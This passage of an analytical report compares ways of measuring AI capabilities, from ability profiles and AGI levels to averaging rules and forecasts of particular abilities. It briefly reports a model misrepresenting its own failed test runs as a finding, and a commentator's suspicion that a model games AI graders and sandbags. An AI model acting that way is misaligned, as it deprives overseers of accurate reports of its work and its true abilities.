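Predictions from the demand ratings worsen least when the questions change, which is when prediction is most useful. Their probabilities are also more realistic. On unseen tasks, the predicted success rates were off by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for the trained language model. Once the questions had ratings, training the predictor took four seconds per model, while training the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

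These results do not show that a model has 18 separate abilities. The predictor still reached 0.74 on unseen benchmarks with only six of the 19 ratings, and 0.70 on unseen tasks with only the ratings for unusualness, length and guessability, which are not supposed to measure ability. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice of dimensions turned out not to matter much, provided that researchers then build predictive models from them. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their 19 ratings with a single rating of overall difficulty, which would have been the most direct test of whether the extra dimensions help.

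The trained predictor's performance on familiar tasks also depends a good deal on patterns that the profile leaves out. It scored 0.84, while a formula that compared the model's 18 abilities with the question's 18 demands reached 0.76 at best, even though the formula was apparently tested on the same questions used to estimate the abilities.

The formula worked slightly better when it penalised weak abilities more than a simple average does (0.76 against 0.74), but penalising them even more brought the figure back down to 0.74. This suggests that strengths partly offset weaknesses, though the differences are small.

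### Do human faculties suit AI?

DeepMind's ten faculties, the ten domains in Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, and most dimensions in profiles of animal consciousness come from research on people. Prunty and colleagues give a good practical reason for testing AI systems on basic human faculties. Employers rarely check whether applicants can keep track of objects or follow a conversation, because nearly all adults can. But an AI system may lack these abilities, however well it does on professional exams.

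Categories based on human faculties don't always suit AI systems. Burnell and colleagues point out that people take in text through sight or touch, whereas language models receive it directly, so their framework has to include text perception as an ability people don't strictly have. A test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can use the internet. Burnell and colleagues also expect AI systems to develop abilities that aren't on their list, and mention that some systems already perceive distance with lasers. For tracking danger, leaving out an ability is worse than wasting some testing on a redundant one, because nobody will see the missing ability improve.

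Even closely related projects list different capabilities. Psychologists consider working memory central to human intelligence, but Zhou and colleagues omitted it from ADeLe because they thought measuring it would reveal little about AI. Prunty and colleagues included it, although three of the five researchers had also worked on ADeLe.

The available tests limit the choice further. Prunty and colleagues started with 18 capabilities and asked two AI models to rate how much each of about 19,500 questions demanded of them. The two raters barely agreed about attention and inhibitory control, or about prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. The researchers dropped both, though both seem likely to matter in long tasks. They then merged the remaining 16 capabilities into eight, because hard questions tend to demand many capabilities at once and the results could not separate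 them. Better benchmarks might support a profile with more dimensions.

Prunty and colleagues profiled six models from Google and OpenAI. All six profiles had much the same shape, with factual knowledge, language and social understanding at the top and reasoning about objects near the bottom. This shape may reflect how developers train models, or it may come from the scales themselves. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 4 on one scale is as hard as level 4 on another, and if the factual knowledge scale rates questions too highly, every model will look strong on knowledge. Testing people on the same questions would help to separate the two explanations. Differences between models on a single dimension are safer to interpret. The clearest was in planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next-best model scored 2.37.

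### What the names of axes hide

Researchers who fit axes to scores don't have to start from a list of human faculties, but they still have to name the axes, and readers may take the names more literally than the data justify. In the Lab's results, for example, every model since 2023 is above every human tier on the "Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning" axis, but nobody thinks the models of 2023 were better at science than committees of experts.

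On the chemistry questions in WMDP, one of the benchmarks behind the axis, people with doctorates in chemistry scored 43%, while the best model scored 81%. On GPQA Diamond, another, skilled people from other fields scored 22%, probably less than they would have got by guessing. These benchmarks cover more material than any one person learns, so they favour broad recall, as the Lab says. "Breadth of scientific recall" would be a more accurate name for the axis.

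"Legacy QA" describes a group of old benchmarks rather than an ability. The eight benchmarks that define this axis most purely were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier. The axis may exist partly because these benchmarks were run on the same generation of models, rather than because they require a common skill. Humans score higher than models on it only because the comparison is with old models. Running the benchmarks on current models would be a cheap way to find out more.

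Naming an axis after its benchmarks can also be misleading. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are claimed to measure with the abilities they measure according to the team's ratings. For each benchmark, it calculated the abilities on both lists as a share of all the abilities on either list. The highest share was 40%, for SciBench, a set of science problems, and the share was zero for nine of the 14. This standard is strict and relies on ADeLe's own ratings, but the results are a good reason not to name an axis after the titles of its benchmarks.

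A better check on an axis's name is whether the axis predicts results on a new test of the named ability. If the Lab's second axis measures scientific reasoning, models that score higher on it should also be better at working out why an experiment failed, even when they can't recall the answer.

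## AGI levels and AGI scores

A profile of ten or more abilities is awkward to quote in a headline or write into a policy, so several organisations have devised rules for combining the abilities into a rank, such as an AGI level, or a percentage, such as an AGI score. When a system's abilities are very uneven, the choice of rule can change the result more than better measurements would.

### A grid of performance and generality

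Morris and colleagues classify a system by how well it performs compared with people and by whether it is narrow (built for a clearly defined task) or general. The examples in this table are theirs and date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
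| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional (originally Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. The tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical work. A system qualifies by its performance in tests, even if nobody uses it.

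Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks to include or how many count as "most". They expected the required share to be very high but below 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. The exact share strongly affects the rating. Suppose a system is at level 5 on two of ten tasks, level 4 on another two, and so on down to level 1 on the last two. If it has to reach a level on 60% of the tasks to earn that rating, it is an Expert AGI. At 80% it is only Competent, and at 90% it is Emerging. When the tasks are ranked from the system's strongest to its weakest, the required share determines which task sets the rating, so a higher share brings the rating closer to the system's level on its weakest task.

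The percentiles are also harder to reach than they seem. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English writing against people who are fluent in English. If the tasks include much professional work, a Competent AGI has to match typical translators, programmers and accountants in their own fields, which no single person can do.

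Breadth, however, has only two values. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed grading generality too, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their version as five levels based on the range of tasks an agent has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column to the grid for systems that are expert in some fields and passable in the rest. Both changes describe uneven systems better, but they also make more pairs of systems impossible to rank. A system that is Expert over a moderate range of tasks cannot be ranked against one that is Competent over a wide range, just as AlphaGo and ChatGPT could not be ranked against each other in the original grid.

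### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shared a scale of its own with its employees. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists five stages:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organisation.

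PYMNTS reports that Reasoners should solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and that OpenAI placed itself at the first stage, close to the second. According to The Edge Singapore, Agents can act on a user's behalf for several days.

These are different accomplishments rather than different amounts of one thing. If a system can have or lack each of the five, there are 32 possible combinations, and only six of them (including having none) fit a ladder on which every stage requires all the earlier ones. AlphaFold has one of the other 26. It helps scientists make discoveries, which is close to the fourth stage, but it can't hold a conversation. People and organizations don't follow the order either. Many people without a doctorate work for days unsupervised, and a grocery chain can run well without inventing anything.

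OpenAI could reply that the stages are a forecast about its own general models, not a law about all systems. That forecast might be right, but the order would then result from what OpenAI chose to build and when, and another developer could reach the stages in a different order. Anyone who expects no inventions from a model until it can work alone for days is relying on that forecast.

It is also hard to tell when a model has reached a stage. OpenAI defines the third stage by how long a system can act for someone, while METR measures tasks by how long a person would need to do them. METR's finding that leading models can finish some week-long software tasks therefore doesn't show that they have reached that stage. The scale also doesn't mark any stage as AGI. According to the newsletter enlightenedspectator, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January 2025 that one could find people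 who would call each of the five stages AGI.

### A separate ladder for each ability

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates each AI ability separately. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes nine five-level scales, which the OECD developed with 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means matching every aspect of the human ability. The experts use their judgement where no good tests exist.

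The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI as of November 2024. It puts AI at level 3 for language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. It puts AI at level 2 for social interaction, problem solving, metacognition, handling objects and robotic intelligence. Most ratings were bound to fall near the middle, making the profile look even, because the experts built the scales with past achievements on the lower levels and unsolved problems on the upper ones.

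For the same reason, level 3 on one scale may be less advanced than level 3 on another. For example, AI doesn't overcome language models' tendency to make things up until level 5 on the knowledge scale, but it should already be able to evaluate its own knowledge critically at level 3 on the metacognition scale. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to harmonise the scales.

The OECD suggests that reaching level 5 on all nine scales could be a benchmark for human-level general intelligence, so the lowest rating decides whether AI meets it. The benchmark is stricter than the definitions of Morris and Hendrycks in one respect, since two of the nine scales concern robots and physical objects. But each rating describes the best available AI on that scale, so the ratings can come from different systems. In 2024, the level 3 for creativity came from AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board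 games, while language models typically reached only level 2. Nine specialised systems could therefore meet the benchmark together even if none of them were general.

The separate ratings are more useful for studying jobs, which doesn't require an overall level. OECD (2026) compared the scales with the demands of different occupations and found that some are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision. The technical report behind the scales, *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025), has a tenth scale, for consciousness. One objection to a five-level scale of consciousness is that some conscious states can't be ranked.

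### The AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. This standard differs from Competent AGI because it requires what one educated person can commonly do rather than the combined skills of many professions.

They chose the abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis. It is named after Raymond Cattell, who separated fluid from crystallised intelligence; his student John Horn, who added further abilities; and John Carroll, who reanalysed hundreds of sets of test results. Below g, the model has broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing, each covering several narrow ones. Visual processing, for instance, includes mentally rotating a shape and finding a path through a maze.

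The AGI score gives ten broad abilities a weight of 10% each. The percentages below show the share of full marks the two models earned for each ability.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
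| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **AGI score** | **27%** | **57%** |

The average doesn't show the zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. In a typical question, the model has to name a person it met yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

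Equal weights are not fully neutral, because the score still depends on how the abilities are divided. Three of the ten abilities concern memory, but earlier versions of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model treated two of them, long-term storage and retrieval, as one broad ability. If the score combined them too and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would get 61% instead of 57%.

These results are from 2025 and are a poor guide to today's leading models. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published one for a newer model. One reason may be that the score specifies tasks but no fixed set of questions. People grade a model on those tasks with the best tests available, which takes more work than running a benchmark and lets graders disagree.

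### Which average?

An arithmetic mean lets a strength make up for a weakness of the same size. Other kinds of mean allow less compensation. The geometric mean multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. The harmonic mean averages the reciprocals of the scores (1 divided by each score) and takes the reciprocal of the result. The minimum uses only the lowest score.

In this example, an uneven system scores 0.9 in eight domains and 0.1 in the other two, and an even system scores 0.6 in all ten. The middle column shows the effect of raising the uneven system's two weak scores from 0.1 to 0.2.

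| Rule | Uneven system | Uneven system, improved | Even system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The original uneven system scores well above the even one on the arithmetic mean but below it under the other three rules. The choice of rule also affects how much progress a forecaster sees. The same small improvement adds 0.02 to the arithmetic mean and 0.18 to the harmonic mean, so a forecaster using the arithmetic mean would see hardly any change, while one using the harmonic mean would see a large gain.

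All four rules give the even system 0.60, because they differ only when scores are uneven. People's abilities are uneven too, but few people would get full marks in mathematics and zero for remembering what happened yesterday. The choice of average therefore matters much more for AI systems than it usually does for people.

The choice of average also matters less near the top of the scale. If the average of ten equally weighted abilities is above 95%, none of them can be below 50%, even if the other nine are perfect. But an average of 90% is possible with a zero in one ability. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Khoja, who helped to create the AGI score, saw a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The choice of average affects that forecast much less than it affects the article's claim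 that GPT-5 is about halfway to AGI.

### A score that penalises unevenness

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, by Fares Fourati, avoids choosing a single average by combining a whole range of them. All four rules belong to one family, the generalised means:

*M*ₚ = (average of *s*ᵢᵖ)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score in domain *i*, and *p* controls how much strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* approaches −∞. Fourati averages *M*ₚ over all *p* from −1 to 1 by dividing the area under its curve by 2, the width of the range. This average is about 0.57 for the uneven system with eight scores of 0.9 and two of 0.1.

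GPT-5 has a coherence score of 24%, and GPT-4 has 7%. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, so a system that can't store memories shouldn't be scored as more than halfway to it.

The argument is reasonable, but the 24% score depends heavily on how it is calculated. A single zero makes the geometric mean and every stricter mean zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a millionth, without which GPT-5's geometric mean would be zero instead of 16%. Nearly all of the coherence score comes from the half of the range where *p* is positive. Averaging over that half alone would have given GPT-5 about 45%.

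The score is also extremely sensitive to small changes when a domain score is near zero. Fourati's formula gives GPT-5 about 23% using Hendrycks and colleagues' published domain scores, which average 57% (Fourati has 58%). If GPT-5 scored 1% for memory storage instead of zero, the result would rise to about 36%. Fourati imagines a successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be 60%, three points higher than GPT-5's, but its coherence score would be about 54%, more than double GPT-5's. Testers can't reliably distinguish 0% from 1% for memory storage, so a small change in the test could cause a jump in the score's trend.

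To support the measure, Fourati points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. By April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 85% on the same puzzles. If that model still had no long-term memory storage, its coherence score could not exceed about 38%, even with full marks for everything else. The earlier match was probably a coincidence of timing, since solving visual puzzles does not require long-term memory.

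The choice of average also matters within each domain. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning combines full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other minds with half marks for induction and none for adapting to unstated rules. A weighted geometric mean of the same five results would be 19%, again with a millionth in place of the zero. Someone who objects to averaging the ten domains has the same reason to object to averaging within them. Applying that objection at every level would leave a long list of individual tasks, and any system will fail some of them.

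### What levels are good for

The main argument for levels is that they give people a shared language. Some researchers said in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could handle so many subjects. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues place the researchers' standard at Emerging AGI and OpenAI's at about Exceptional AGI, three levels higher. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may find that they agree about the systems but define AGI differently.

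That confusion persists. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether the model met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A claim that Astra was a Competent or an Expert AGI would have been easier to test, though still not easy, because nobody has settled which tasks count. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a developer who chooses the tasks can pick ones that produce the verdict it wants. The paper accepts that it would be odd to deny generality to a system that does expert work across a wide range of paid jobs, but the developer still shouldn't choose the jobs.

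Levels can also serve as fixed milestones. A benchmark stops being useful once models master it, whereas the OECD points out that human abilities are fairly stable and so provide a lasting reference. Levels require only that performances can be ranked, not that the steps between them are equal, so they avoid the objection that nobody has an interval scale of capability. However, they report progress coarsely. A system that improves from the 49th to the 51st percentile on most tasks gains a level, while one that improves from the 51st to the 89th does not.

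Uneven abilities are a more serious problem. In 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy. Abilities are still uneven, though the gaps are now in different areas. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's results differ greatly between science and puzzles. A single overall level for a current model would be too low for science and too high for puzzles.

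This makes a level a poor guide to risk. Morris and colleagues suggest which dangers are likely at each level, with misuse by people prominent at the lower levels, job losses at Expert, and extreme risks such as AI deceiving its operators at Exceptional and above. These expectations are sensible for an evenly developed system, but an Emerging AGI can have a few abilities at Expert level, and a dangerous project may need only those few. They also recommend that developers publish the mixture of levels behind a system's overall rating, and they lean towards testing dangerous abilities as part of any AGI benchmark. A developer that follows this advice publishes both a profile and a level, which is more useful than publishing either alone.

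### When the weakest ability should decide

A minimum rule is right when a job needs every ability on the list and nothing can substitute for a missing one. Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to manage patients' medication without supervision. The system has to know the drugs, read the records correctly, remember what it changed last week and recognise when to call a doctor. Excellent knowledge of drugs doesn't make up for forgetting last week's changes, so the hospital should judge the system by the weakest of these four abilities. The rule also suits a developer's claim to have built a fully general system, because one ordinary thing that most people can do and the system can't is enough to refute it.

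Khoja and Hiscott write that a full system is arguably "only as strong as its weakest link", although the AGI score they are explaining is an arithmetic mean. If the score were the lowest of its component scores instead, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, and the large improvement between them would not show.

It would be a serious mistake to base warnings on a system's weakest ability. A system with no long-term memory can still write malicious software or explain how to make a pathogen more infectious. Hendrycks and colleagues list several strategically important kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. They include Pandemic AI, which could create a virus capable of causing a pandemic; Cyberwarfare AI, which could carry out sophisticated attacks on infrastructure; and Recursive AI, which could do all the research needed to build better AI. A government that waited for every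 ability to reach a human level could act too late on all three.

A better rule takes the lowest score among the abilities each danger requires, then uses the highest of those results as the warning level. Suppose that a cyberattack requires coding and planning, and that a biological attack requires biology and laboratory troubleshooting. A model scores 0.9 for coding, 0.7 for planning, 0.9 for biology, 0.4 for troubleshooting and 0 for long-term memory. Its readiness is 0.7 for a cyberattack, limited by planning, and 0.4 for a biological attack, limited by troubleshooting. Either attack would be bad enough by itself, so the warning level should be the higher of the two, 0.7. An alarm set at 0.6 would go off under this rule, but not under one that used the average of all five scores, which is 0.58, or the lowest, which is 0.

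Even the lowest score among the abilities that one danger requires can rise too late to serve as a warning if something can substitute for the missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to get around a weakness. Developers already give models very long working memories to compensate for their lack of long-term memory, and search tools to compensate for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such workarounds brittle. They also consider very long working memories expensive, and expect them to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. But some attacks may take only hours, and an attacker may not mind the expense. A person can also fill the gap. If someone with laboratory experience does the troubleshooting in the example, the model only has to supply the biology, and the relevant score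 rises from 0.4 to 0.9 without any change in the model.

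## How well a general score predicts a particular ability

Most fears about AI concern particular abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone grow a virus. A general index can help people anticipate these abilities only if it predicts results on tests it was not built from. Existing indices do this fairly well for models released years apart, but much less well for models released within a few months of each other.

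### Predicting time horizons

METR's time horizons provide the best evidence for a general index. Ho and colleagues' capability index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 75% for the science exam GPQA Diamond and 62% for the median benchmark. Six of the 18 benchmarks with enough data did better than the index, including FrontierMath at 97%. But each of the six had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, about half as many as the index had, so their high figures may be luck.

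SWE-Bench Verified's predictions were worse than giving every model the average horizon, which is surprising because it tests coding and most of METR's tasks involve software. Small numbers may explain this too, as may the fact that many of the scores in the table came from outside testers, who gave different models different tools. Combining dozens of benchmarks averages out some of these quirks, which is a practical reason to use an index even when only one ability matters.

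Even with 85% of the variance explained, the typical prediction error is √0.15, or about 39%, of the standard deviation among models. If the horizons had a standard deviation of three doublings, the typical error would be about 1.2 doublings. In about four cases out of ten, the true horizon would be more than double the prediction or less than half of it.

Capability estimates and time horizons also fit each other partly because both have risen year after year. Someone who knew only a model's release date could therefore predict its time horizon fairly well. It would be more impressive if the index could predict which of two models released within a few months of each other had the longer horizon.

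Other work suggests that general scores carry over to new kinds of task. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* found that a few general components taken from simple benchmarks predicted GPT-4's performance on agentic tasks. In Zhu's study, the average of eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in scores on a withheld test of professional work. Ho and colleagues report a similar figure of 81% for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but their fit included those scores, so the figure measures how well one number summarises existing results rather than how well it predicts results on a new test.

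### Checking the forecasts against 2026

In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 units of capability a year. At that rate, the best models would reach about 4.4 units by October 2028. On the ECI scale, where one unit is 24 points, the same forecast gives about 167 for November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 that month, about seven points above the forecast, or roughly half a year of progress at the forecast rate.

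They had already found a smaller underestimate when they tested the method on past data. A line through the best models up to September 2024, a cutoff they chose as a hard case, slightly underestimated the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived just then. Both underestimates show the weakness of extending a trend without a theory of what drives it.

The link between the index and time horizons has held up better. Ho and colleagues' conversion, where *C* is capability in their units, is

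horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

In October 2026 GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 169, which is about 3.45 of these units, so the formula predicts a horizon of 57 hours. METR found in its November update that models such as Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or some 40 hours. The match is partly luck, because an error of three ECI points would change the prediction by a factor of 1.6, and "about a working week" isn't a precise 50% horizon. Still, GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 table, had a horizon of little more than two hours, and the formula was roughly right for tasks nearly twenty times as long.

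### Close rivals at real work

Office work is a harder test for the index, because most benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to grade. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on eleven tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. The tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of new studies. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt without human help. The score was the share of items on a marking scheme that the work satisfied, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over.

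Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead at 65%, although the ECI clearly separates them. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that Astra is more capable at 99%. In November, by contrast, Hong found a 17-point gap at work between two models that roughly tied on the ECI.

| Model | ECI | Score on Epoch AI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
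| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | 65% |

From one version to the next, Anthropic's model gained 8 points on the index and 17 on the work tasks, while OpenAI's gained about 5 on the index and none on the work tasks. This comparison is valid only to the extent that the tasks and grading stayed the same. Epoch AI has already removed a task that involved making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score will understate progress.

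Eleven tasks with one attempt each also give only a rough average. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. October's tie would then be compatible with a real lead of up to 15 points for either model, so it is weak evidence against the index. November's 17-point gap would be just large enough to make a true tie unlikely.

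The details suggest why work scores and index scores diverge. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style but still produced a cluttered graph, while a human designer drew a simple one. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

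Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes something similar in GPT-6.2 Astra. In his view, the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and it is very good at producing what an AI grader will reward. If he is right, this could explain the gap, because automatic grading would overrate such a model and Epoch AI graded its work tasks by hand. But his view is a commentator's impression, supported mainly by users' reports, and nobody has tested it directly.

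Results on freelance projects are similar. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 paid projects, including architecture, animation and 3D design. Human judges compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The difference between Fable 5 (38 projects) and GPT-5.5 (15 projects) is too large to be chance.

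The ECI did little to predict it. At the start of September, the Pro version of GPT-5.5 was less than 1.5 ECI points behind Fable 5. Under the ECI's formula, raising a score from 6.3% to 15.8% should take about 5 ECI points if the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI, and about 13 if it is as shallow as WeirdML. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 may have a somewhat lower ECI than the Pro version, which would explain some of the difference.

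### Judging research ideas

AI research is a particularly important ability to predict, because models that can do it may speed up progress in everything else. Part of research is telling good ideas from bad ones. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) devised a test of this called *TASTE*, in which a model picks the better AI safety proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 77% that the researchers estimated people would score.

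In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) later ran the test on newer models. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, even though Astra is level with the best model on the ECI. The test's 92 pairs are too few to show that models are getting worse at judging research. A model that guessed every time would score between 40% and 60% on 95% of such tests, so even the original best score is hard to tell from guessing, and a fall from 60% to 50% could easily be due to chance. The gap between the best model and people is less likely to be due to chance.

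A noisy test can also make an ability look less closely related to general capability than it is. Suppose that models' true scores on TASTE had a standard deviation of 4 points and a correlation of 0.9 with general capability. With 92 pairs, chance adds noise with a standard deviation of about 5.2 points. True differences would then account for 37% of the variance in measured scores, and the measured correlation would be around 0.9 × √0.37, or 0.55. A researcher who saw that result might think that research judgement was largely separate from general capability, even though the true correlation in this example is 0.9.

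GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on another test, TasteVal, which is supposed to measure taste in choosing experiments. Mowshowitz suspects that it tests designing them more than choosing them, and that leaked answers may have raised Astra's score. He also warns that Astra may be *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing worse than it can. If it did so on TASTE, its score there would understate its ability. Neither test is yet good enough to establish whether judgement in research rises with the ECI.

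### From the exam to the laboratory

AI models did very well on biology tests, but the benefit was hard to see when people used them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

Judging by test scores from the same period, most people would have expected a large effect. Models had scored above committees of experts on the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's science axis since 2023, though mainly because its questions test broad recall. A novice in a laboratory also needs steady hands and has to notice when something has gone wrong. She may not know what to ask the model, or may not recognise a bad answer. The trial measured what a person could do with a model, which is closer than an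 exam of the model alone to what a risk threshold for helping novices is about.

The trial was too small to rule out that the models helped. Assuming two equal groups and a 5% completion rate among unaided novices, the models would have to raise that rate to about 20% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect. A doubling to 10% would usually go undetected, yet it could matter a great deal if the tasks were steps towards a weapon. The result is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much stronger.

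### Cybersecurity scores

Cybersecurity scores have stayed closer to general ones. Mantell and Stewart reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 169 on the general ECI and at 171 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Some of this agreement is automatic to the extent that the two indices use the same benchmarks.

The trends in cybersecurity and the general index are harder to compare. Claude Mythos Preview scored 165 on cybersecurity in April, and the best score rose to 171 with the models released in September. That is about 14 points a year, close to the 15 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the general index. But GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March, and the rate measured from that score is 28 points a year. With so few models, the starting point determines whether cybersecurity seems to be improving at the same rate as the general index or much faster. Some of the scores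 also come from only a few tests.

A model's position on the index is also a poor guide to what it can break into. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry calculates how far GLM-5.3, the best model that anyone can download, trails the leaders. GLM-5.3 scores 160. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which the same model attacked six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Software makers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and GLM-5.3 used these fixes to find the flaws they repaired. It built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer, without human input and for about $1,000 per version.

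The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome, although they think better prompting or a stronger model might succeed. A model with a score of 160 therefore succeeded against one browser and failed against the other. A forecaster who watched only the leading models would also have missed that a model half a year behind them could already do this much harm.

Single cybersecurity tests can mislead in other ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 42.4% on one cybersecurity test and 100% on another, ExploitBench, which therefore can't measure any further improvement. OpenAI also added new tests because the model's exposure to past vulnerabilities may have affected its results. A high score could reflect memory of known flaws rather than skill at finding new ones.

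### Telling the errors apart

When a model does better or worse at something than its general score predicts, its abilities may really be uneven. But the test may also be poor, or testers may have given the models different prompts and tools.

Equipment is the easiest of these to check, because testers can keep the model and the test the same and change only the set-up. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at maximum effort, but according to Mowshowitz it ties with its main rivals at 62 at the next setting down, so its lead depends on the setting as much as on the model. On the Remote Labor Index, the best success rate rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% with Fable 5, but the newer models also had better *scaffolding*, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Running an older model with the new scaffolding would show how much of the rise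 came from the scaffolding. For a dangerous ability, the set-up that matters is the best one an attacker could assemble, and results from a weaker one will look too reassuring.

Researchers can check a test by testing the same ability on different material. Epoch AI did this with Slay the Spire, a strategy card game that has been out for nearly a decade, so models have been trained on a lot of text about it. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. Epoch AI then tested models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of its games at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's. Since models have been trained on much less text about the new game, memory can't explain all of their success.

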